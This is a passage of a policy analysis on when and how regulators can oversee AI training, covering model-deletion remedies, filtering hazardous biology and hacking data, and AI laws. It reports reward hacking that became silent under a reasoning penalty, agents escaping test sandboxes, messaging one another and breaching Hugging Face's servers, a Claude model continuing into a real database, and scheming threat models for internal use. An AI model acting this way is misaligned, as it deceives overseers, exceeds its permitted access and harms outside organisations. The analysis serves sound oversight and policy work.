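All three companies settled, so no court tested the limits of the FTC's power. Their models were also narrow. A photo app can keep working without its face recogniser, but a similar order against a leading chatbot would destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that many businesses use every day. EU regulators have a comparable power. According to the Board's opinion, they may order a developer to erase an unlawfully used dataset or the model itself, if that is proportionate. Velli (2024) notes that erasing personal data may be technically complex once a model has learned from it.

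*Bartz v Anthropic* shows how closely the remedy depends on where the wrong occurred. The judge held that training on the books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In the 2025 settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, along with any copies. It did not have to destroy or retrain a model. The authors also kept the right to sue over outputs.

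No court or regulator appears to have ordered a company to destroy a large general-purpose model. In 2024 Ireland's regulator took the social network X to court for training its chatbot, Grok, on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to stop using the posts, but the announced terms concerned the data rather than any version of Grok already trained on it. The *New York Times* has asked a US court to order the destruction of the OpenAI models that incorporate its articles. US copyright law lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies, so the request depends heavily on whether a model's weights count as a copy.

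The Munich injunctions forbid OpenAI and Suno to reproduce particular works in their models. To comply, the companies would in practice have to remove nine lyrics and six compositions from the weights, obtain a licence, or withdraw the models. Neither ruling is final. The order about Suno's weights covers copies in Germany, where the company kept its model on servers. Suno could move the servers, but the court separately prohibited it from offering the model to people in Germany.

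### How a company could prove it had complied

A company ordered to delete a whole model can confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, as Everalbum had to. The regulator then needs to know about backups, fine-tuned versions and published copies. It also has to decide whether the order covers newer models trained on text generated by the deleted one. Words such as "in part" might cover them, but a company with poor records may not know which of its models are affected.

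Removing one song or one patient from a model that stays in use is harder to prove. If the company retrained the model, an inspector can search the new dataset and check in the training logs that the run didn't start from an old checkpoint. If it edited the weights, the inspector has to rely largely on tests, which can take many attempts, as GEMA found. Suppose the edited model still produces a melody once in every 176 attempts. An inspector who ran the prompt 100 times would miss it 57% of the time, and would need about 526 attempts for a 95% chance of hearing it. Those attempts cover only one prompt and one song. The inspector would also need to test the model after fine-tuning it and after storing its weights at lower precision, because both have restored supposedly deleted text.

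The Munich judges treat a work stored in the weights as a copy even if users can't reliably get it out, so an output filter would not satisfy an order about the weights. But GEMA proved that the weights contained the songs by getting the model to output them. Once a filter blocks those outputs, someone outside the company can no longer show that the copy exists, and the court would have to give an expert access to the model itself.

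Copyright owners can often resolve the problem more simply, by licensing their work. GEMA wants licence fees for both training and outputs, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and a licence would make the lyrics stored in the model lawful without changing its weights. A patient whose file leaked, however, is unlikely to want payment in exchange for leaving it in the model.

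## Can dangerous knowledge and bad behaviour be kept out during training?

Governments also want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, and whether it will cheat on the work people give it. Such abilities and behaviour are harder to control through the training data than leaked phone numbers or copied songs. A model learns to hack from a huge number of documents, most of them harmless, and it can learn to cheat from the way the developer rewards it.

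### Forecasting what a model will be able to do

A regulator who wants to stop a dangerous model before it exists needs to forecast its abilities. Developers can already forecast a model's loss, but loss is a poor guide to its abilities. Biderman and colleagues cite recent studies that also forecast scores on some standard tests, though they still regard predicting most abilities and safety-related behaviour as an open challenge.

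One difficulty is that loss is an average over every kind of text. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kangaslahti and others, which found that a smooth overall loss curve can hide sudden gains in particular skills. The gains show up only when researchers measure the loss separately for different types of text. Also, near the point where an ability appears, training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can produce models that behave differently, so a single small run may be misleading.

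In tasks with many steps, a small error in forecasting a model's success at each step becomes a large error in forecasting its success at the whole task. NIST, the US standards agency, tests models on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting each step right and one mistake ends the attack. At 93% per step, the model completes the attack about 10% of the time (0.93 to the 32nd power). At 97%, it succeeds about 38% of the time. A developer's forecast of 95% per step, give or take two points, would be very accurate, but it would still leave the chance of a complete attack anywhere between about 10% and 38%.

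Real models can recover from mistakes, so these figures only illustrate the problem. One possible remedy is to count partial progress. In NIST's test, Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts but reached step 17 on average. The best US models averaged 28.5 steps. Tracking the average step across checkpoints would probably give a developer an earlier warning than counting only completed attacks.

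A forecast also requires someone to have thought of the ability and built a test for it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning shows. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it didn't exist yet.

For now, a regulator can't rely on forecasts to decide which training runs to allow. The alternative is to keep dangerous material out of the training data and hope that the model never acquires dangerous abilities.

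### Filtering hazardous biology out of the dataset

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a separate stage with more specialised text.

Their filter had two steps. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of words such as "pathogen", which came to about 8% of the pretraining documents. A small language model could then screen the flagged documents for removal. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this second step and removed everything the program had flagged. When they used the second step, in the shorter final stage, the model classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless,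 which reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5%.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. That share should be even smaller for larger models, because the amount of text to filter doesn't depend on the model's size.

To measure hazardous knowledge, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about subjects such as modifying viruses. The questions stand in for more dangerous information that nobody wants to publish in a test. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version that measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the choices side by side.

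On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge and common sense did not appear to drop. But the researchers left virology and medical genomics out of their test of harmless biology, because those subjects overlap so much with the hazardous questions. The result doesn't show that a filtered model would still be useful to a vaccine researcher.

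### How filtering compares with later safeguards

The study is especially useful for the question of timing because O'Brien and colleagues pursued the same goal during pretraining and afterwards. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that a developer adds to a finished model. Circuit breaking trains a small set of extra weights to scramble the model's internal activity on hazardous text while leaving its activity on other text alone. The table summarises the results.

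| Test | Filtered dataset | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Worked | Worked about as well |
| After fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text | Still worked | Soon failed |
| After fine-tuning on hazardous biology | Still worked after 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| With the answer supplied in the prompt | Failed | Worked |
| With hazardous fine-tuning and the answer supplied | Failed | Failed |

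The fine-tuning results are the strongest evidence for acting early. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on about 300 million tokens of biology papers of the kind they had filtered out. By their estimate, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with later safeguards. This fits findings that a little retraining often restores knowledge that unlearning left in the weights, since a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

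In absolute terms, 300 million tokens is not much protection. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $70 at the $2 per chip-hour used earlier. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker could easily train for longer, but they think collecting good material would be harder, since the public questions and the papers that go with them cost more than $200,000 to produce. That obstacle would last only until someone shared a suitable collection, which other attackers could then copy for free.

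The safeguards in the comparison also dated from 2024 or earlier. Some unlearning methods published in 2026 resist relearning much better, so filtering's lead over the best current methods may be smaller.

Filtering still fails when a user supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason. Circuit breaking prevented this, and models with both protections did best across the attacks overall. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model on hazardous text and also gave it the abstract, no combination of safeguards worked.

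O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That argument is weaker for an agent that can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds. A hosted model's ability to use outside information can also be useful, because the company could keep hazardous biology out of the weights and let only vetted researchers connect the model to a database that contains it.

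The researchers also went further than filtering and tried teaching the model false biology. They had another model rewrite the papers with errors and added the altered papers to the last stage of training. This did little to suppress the knowledge and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

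### Filtering hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on a far larger model, to remove hacking knowledge rather than biology. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

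To measure the effect of these precautions, the company also trained a similar version without them. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting real software flaws, the version without precautions solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The precautions doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. By Moonshot's count, this put the model behind a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. On that measure, Moonshot met its aim of not setting a new record among open models. But the model still scored 48 points higher than the previous version, compared with 57 points higher without the precautions, so they prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

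Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested the released model on three new simulated networks. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that it did about as well as an Anthropic model from June, making it the first open model to reach that level. AISI found that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held since July, when it estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Any delay the filtering caused in the spread of hacking ability was too small to stand out in these estimates.

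Moonshot's experiment may not show what filtering from the start could achieve. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) infers from the similar sizes of Kimi K3 and the new model that Moonshot built both on the same base and changed mainly the later training. If so, the base had probably already learned from hacking material before the company removed any. The precautions would have limited what the model practised afterwards but left much of what it already knew in its weights.

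If Maier is right that the base model is the same, the rise from 33.3% to 81% came almost entirely from later training, which a forecast of pretraining loss would not have covered.

### Why a skill may be harder to filter than a fact

A particular fact about a virus may appear in only a few papers. If a developer removes them from the training data, the model can't easily work the fact out from the rest of biology. Hacking is harder to filter out because a model can learn the skills it needs from ordinary programming text. To exploit a flaw, it has to read unfamiliar code, guess where the programmer made a mistake, write a short program to test the guess, and keep trying when it fails. Removing hacking guides takes away some known tricks and worked examples, but a capable programmer can rediscover many of them or look them up.

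To remove a model's skill at finding software flaws as thoroughly as O'Brien and colleagues removed facts about viruses, a developer would have to delete much of what makes the model good at coding. That would also hurt defenders, who use the same skill to find flaws before criminals do. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect and secure older software that gets little attention.

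This explanation is plausible, but comparing the two cases doesn't prove it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the biology models. Moonshot's model had to carry out tasks, while the biology models only had to answer questions. O'Brien and colleagues may also have filtered at an earlier stage than Moonshot did. Any of these differences could account for some of the gap. A fairer comparison would use models of several sizes, with both subjects filtered from pretraining, and test them on facts and practical tasks in each subject.

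Such a comparison might also make the biology result look less reassuring. O'Brien and colleagues point out that their questions measure knowledge related to biological risks, not the ability to cause harm, which may also require tools, images and practical planning. Someone trying to make a weapon would need help with laboratory problems as well as facts about viruses. If a larger model reasons well in general and can search the literature, filtering may prevent less of that help than the multiple-choice scores suggest.

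A regulator could therefore reasonably require developers to keep narrow, dangerous facts out of the training data, as long as they must still test the finished model. An inspector could check just as easily that hacking guides had been removed, by searching the dataset, but would learn little about how well the model can hack.

### Filtering out bad behaviour

Filtering is even less dependable when the aim is to change how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies by other researchers that removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on models from one of these studies and found that the filtered models were not consistently better at resisting harmful fine-tuning.

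Those two studies suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. For example, a model that has never read an insult may be worse at recognising a request for one. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies, such as a willingness to be rude or to go along with harmful requests, but not to precise knowledge. Almost any model that can write English can be rude, but a model can't describe a laboratory technique it has never read about. They present this as a guess that fits the results so far.

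Waiting until after pretraining doesn't solve the problem either. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that social bias from pretraining persists through fine-tuning, and point out that fine-tuning on people's preferences can add new biases from the raters.

Some bad behaviour may have little to do with the text a model is trained on. Constantin reports that in August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and searched the internet for the answers. A model can learn such behaviour during reinforcement learning if cheating earns it a reward. The developer then has to change the rewards, and a careless change can make the behaviour harder to detect.

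### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Suppose a developer asks a model to write a sorting program and rewards it if the program passes three tests. The model could write a real sorting program, or it could take a shortcut and write one that only prints the three expected answers. Researchers call this shortcut reward hacking. When a model does this, the shortcut will often appear in its written reasoning, where the developer can easily notice it.

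It is tempting to penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Say that passing the tests earns 1 point, and that the penalty is also 1 point. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, so it earns 0.4 points on average. A shortcut that the model writes about earns 1 − 1 = 0. A shortcut that it doesn't write about earns the full point. Training strengthens whatever earns the most, so this penalty favours silent cheating over honest work. (The numbers are invented.)

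Google found something like this in one of its own training runs, where it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. In a passage that Cheng quotes, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

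If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 at the start there were about 1,260 at the end. The number the model took silently would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. Someone who judged the run only by the wording would have reported a large improvement.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. The model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. It is not evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, because models often find more of them as reinforcement learning goes on. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

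Dragan and Popa (2026) use the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Following that policy takes some care, since in this case the penalty was applied to the reasoning by mistake.

The episode shows how a poorly written early rule could backfire. If a law required developers to reduce the shortcuts that appear in a model's reasoning, a developer could comply by training the model to stop mentioning them. A better rule would require developers to record what each grader could see during training and to run at least one test of behaviour that doesn't affect the rewards. For coding tasks, that test could check the model's programs with inputs the model has never encountered.

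Earlier checkpoints would help here too. An inspector who could run the same tasks on them and on the finished model would see that the model used to mention its shortcuts more often, and could check whether it had stopped taking them. With only the finished model, the inspector would find few mentions of hacking in its reasoning and might take this as a sign of honesty.

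## What happens before release, and which laws reach it

Many AI rules take effect when a developer releases a model, on the assumption that a model can do little harm before outsiders can use it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI had never planned to release the model mainly responsible for its incident, so a rule that takes effect at release would not have covered that model.

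### The incidents of summer 2026

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning. Many training tasks gave the models no internet access and no way to communicate with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents running on these models got around both restrictions. One left a message for other agents on a shared internal service on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't realise how serious it was. They repaired the service and restarted the company's hacking tests.

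The tests asked models to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere, and from 10 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own models four days later.

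OpenAI already used software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but not on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The tests also left out safeguards that customers' versions have, which made the model more likely to attack infrastructure than it would have been as a product. In later experiments, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software reduced this tendency, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

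After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a testing partner's environment was connected by mistake. The models therefore treated most of the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

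In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. Its written reasoning showed in all four runs that it had recognised the system as real, and it continued anyway. A newer research model stopped when it found similar evidence. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison of the models. The two affected organisations Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

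Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If such runs were spread evenly, an outside tester who watched 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of seeing one. Developers run so many tests that even rare failures can harm several organisations.

Government testers can have the same problem. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Axios reports that Meta's models also hacked real systems during tests before deployment.

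OpenAI locked away the weights of the model responsible and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks. In late August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. It now asks outside testers to isolate their systems, check that each task has a solution, and watch the runs live, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). All these measures were voluntary, as was the company's later delay to pretraining.

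The incidents show that risk begins before release, but not that most harm happens then. The known damage was limited, and hacking tests are an unusually risky use of a model. The critical point seems to be when a developer first gives a model tools and lets it act. Before then, the main danger is that someone steals the weights. OpenAI's agents were evading restrictions during reinforcement learning, before the tests that led to the breach.

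### Months of use inside the company

Developers often use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

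Developers use part of the delay for safety work, such as teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. Meanwhile, their employees use the model to write software and to help develop its successors. Anthropic reports that its staff each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of that code.

Employees may also get a riskier version of the model than the public does. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which companies use for research. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental software or start training runs, which a customer's chatbot normally can't do.

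*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, focuses on two dangers of internal use. First, a company could automate its AI research with a scheming model, which secretly pursues goals its developers don't share. The model could then gain access to more computing power and influence later models without anyone noticing. Second, AI could speed up a company's research so much that the company acquires enormous power before governments or the public realise, which could threaten democratic institutions.

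The Hugging Face incident makes the first danger more credible, because agents gained access nobody had given them and the company took weeks to understand what was happening. But in its investigation, OpenAI mainly attributes the incident to cheating and persistence on impossible tasks. It doesn't describe a secret long-term goal, and the second danger remains hypothetical.

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test for scheming before internal use, limit which employees can use the most capable models, and share their safety findings with selected government agencies. The economic case for auditing a finished model also applies to an audit before internal use, but that audit would need to be quick because some safety problems appear only when employees use the model. Internal use is also easier to stop than a public release if nobody has stolen the weights.

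### The rules and what triggers them

The table compares the main rules on frontier models. New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027, and the American executive order is voluntary.

| Rule | Trigger | What the developer must provide | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations | Early notice, risk assessments, tests, security measures and reports of serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office |
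| California's SB 53 | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | A public safety framework, a report at release and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general enforces the law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's, for models with a link to New York | Much the same, plus registration | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
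| China's generative AI rules | Offering a service to the public in China, with filing if it could influence public opinion | Lawful training data, a security assessment and a filing | The Cyberspace Administration of China |
| US Executive Order 14409 | The developer volunteers a model with advanced hacking abilities | Access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | The National Security Agency and other agencies |

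The EU imposes the earliest duty, requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. Companies book chips and plan the size of a run well in advance, so they will often know before pretraining starts. The AI Office learns from the notice that a large model is coming, but it can't learn from it whether the model will memorise medical records or help with hacking.

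Developers of models above the threshold must also assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can show compliance, which includes assessing and reducing these risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development. Kwon and Casper point out that companies choose their own risk tiers and decide when a model has changed enough to need another assessment. A company that fine-tunes an internal model every day could judge each change minor, even if the changes add up to a much more capable model.

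The EU AI Act probably also applies to internal use. It covers an AI system that a company puts into service "for own use", and a recital (an explanatory passage in the law) treats the underlying model as if the company had put it on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal models doing real work would be covered, though no court has tested this reading.

California's law explicitly addresses internal use. Large developers must describe how they manage the risks of that use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also review their assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. But the law doesn't define "extensively", so a company could move from a few experiments to relying on a model for most of its programming without a clear point at which it must do the review.

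SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It's unclear whether the Hugging Face breach would count. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour. OpenAI designed its tests to make models hack, but not to make them escape, so lawyers could argue either way.

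New York shortens the normal reporting deadline to 72 hours. Large developers must also register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew every two years. California leaves open how the government knows whom to regulate. Registration solves that problem, but it doesn't reveal which models a registered company is using internally.

### China's rules on training data

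China regulates training data more directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require developers to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal data. Before launching a public-facing service that could influence public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities.

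A 2024 technical standard sets numerical thresholds for this. A company should reject a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes political material the government forbids. Reviewers then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the dataset, and at least 96% must pass. The company also has to test the model's answers with a bank of at least 2,000 questions.

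Officials mostly check compliance with these training rules before launch. The rules show that a government can set a measurable standard for a dataset, but this one is a poor fit for memorised personal data. A dataset of a billion documents could pass with up to 40 million unacceptable ones, and a random sample of 4,000 would almost certainly miss one hospital's leaked files. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they wouldn't cover a purely internal model.

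### A voluntary order and a compulsory withdrawal

The United States has no general federal law on frontier models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for early government access to models. Companies can also ask whether a model still "under development" is capable enough to be covered. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

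Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company withdrew both models from everyone. Officials had reportedly learned that users could bypass safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. The department allowed some trusted partners to use the models again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later.

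Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The government approved a wider launch in early July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because companies now know what may happen if they refuse a "voluntary" request. The centre opposes much of what the administration does, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which is more sympathetic to the administration's technology policy, reached the same conclusion in June.

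The argument is persuasive about how the government treated those two companies. OpenAI waited for approval that no statute required, two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. It's harder to say how the system works for everyone else, because the administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown.

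Critics propose different remedies. Before the export controls, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order had created a useful structure but should have made it mandatory. Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods, with public disclosure and court review. One statute could both make the tests compulsory and limit what the president can do with the results.

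### How unreleased models escape

Even if the American system amounts to licensing, it applies to a model's release. The framework gives the government access to a model shortly before outside partners receive it, so a company that keeps a model to itself never reaches that point. The order's phrase "under development" might allow earlier testing, but the America First Policy Institute notes that the order doesn't specify whether the government would get access during development, or at what stage.

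The export controls had a similar gap. According to the institute, a leaked version of the letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not their successors, and some reports suggest that Anthropic finished training a successor in late June. If so, foreign employees could have used the more capable model while the government restricted the older ones. The institute also says the government knows little about companies such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model.

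The institute proposes that any model, whatever its stage of development, qualify for disclosure once it matches or beats the company's best on the classified test. The government could then get access or, under a lighter version, monthly reports. This would avoid arguments over what counts as release. But the classified test measures only hacking, so it could miss a model that excels at biology or AI research. The institute suggests similar tests for other dangers once they become serious enough.

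The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in Congress, shows how hard it is to write a law that covers AI models before release. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request. However, the bill only forbids deploying a model without complying, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could break the law with an internal model for years before anyone found out.

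### Does the EU's research exemption cover the tests?

The summer's incidents have become a test of how far the EU AI Act applies before a model is released. In October 2026, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report.

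Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers quickly questioned whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and OpenAI had no plans to sell the model mainly responsible for its breach. On a plain reading, the exemption covers this kind of activity.

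The argument for applying the Act is that its duties to manage risk begin before release. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This helps the Commission only if a test that accidentally reaches the real world counts as such testing, and the Act's definition seems to describe planned trials.

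The Commission may have a stronger case where a company had already released the model. OpenAI acknowledges that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also played a smaller role in the Hugging Face breach. The company had begun a limited release of GPT-5.6 two weeks earlier. A company would find it harder to claim the exemption for pre-market activity if its model was already on sale in the EU. For the research model, the Commission would probably have to show that OpenAI had put it into service for its own use, and a hacking test is a weak example of that.

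As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

A ruling that the exemption applies would leave a large gap in the law, because the most capable models often run with the fewest safeguards during tests. But covering every test could discourage companies from looking for dangerous abilities. The Commission could avoid both problems by not regulating what developers research and holding them responsible for keeping tests contained.

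### What regulators can see during training

Regulators see little of a training run while it is under way. European officials learn from a notice that a large run is planned or has begun. If the company keeps the model to itself, they mainly receive a high-level description of its safety procedures, because the detailed report on a model's abilities is due only when the model goes on the market. California gets quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, without the test data behind them. Kwon and Casper found no provision in either California's or New York's law for independently verifying those summaries.

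Quarterly reports are also slow compared with training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. It discarded three days of reinforcement learning, returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the tasks. In April, it stopped changing its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month to check them, and found problems in more than 10%. A regulator who read about these events three months later could judge whether the company had acted sensibly, but could no longer influence the company's decisions.

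Some regulators can demand more. The Commission, for example, can request documents and evaluate general-purpose models that the Act covers. Kwon and Casper point out that officials need to know that a model exists, and roughly what it can do, before they know what to ask for. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by stationing inspectors with access to live data at power plants. None of the AI laws described here places an inspector at a developer.

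Independent testers have sometimes had better access than governments. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated the OpenAI incident with Redwood Research, a safety research group, and METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony about it in September. Anthropic has offered METR all the transcripts from its own incidents and the chance to run the models involved. But testers get this kind of access only if the company invites them, and in these cases it came after the harm.

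European privacy regulators have stronger powers over personal data than the AI Office does. The GDPR applies to training, so they don't have to wait for a release. They can demand the data and enter a company's premises to inspect its equipment. If they suspected that a training run included leaked patient files, they could ask for the dataset and have someone test a checkpoint. But they would need a reason to suspect it, and before release there are no users to complain.

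The warning may therefore have to come from an employee. California requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for safety concerns and protects some of the staff who report them. According to Kwon and Casper, the protection covers people responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with a different job might not be protected for reporting that agents were leaving one another messages, as they did at OpenAI in May.
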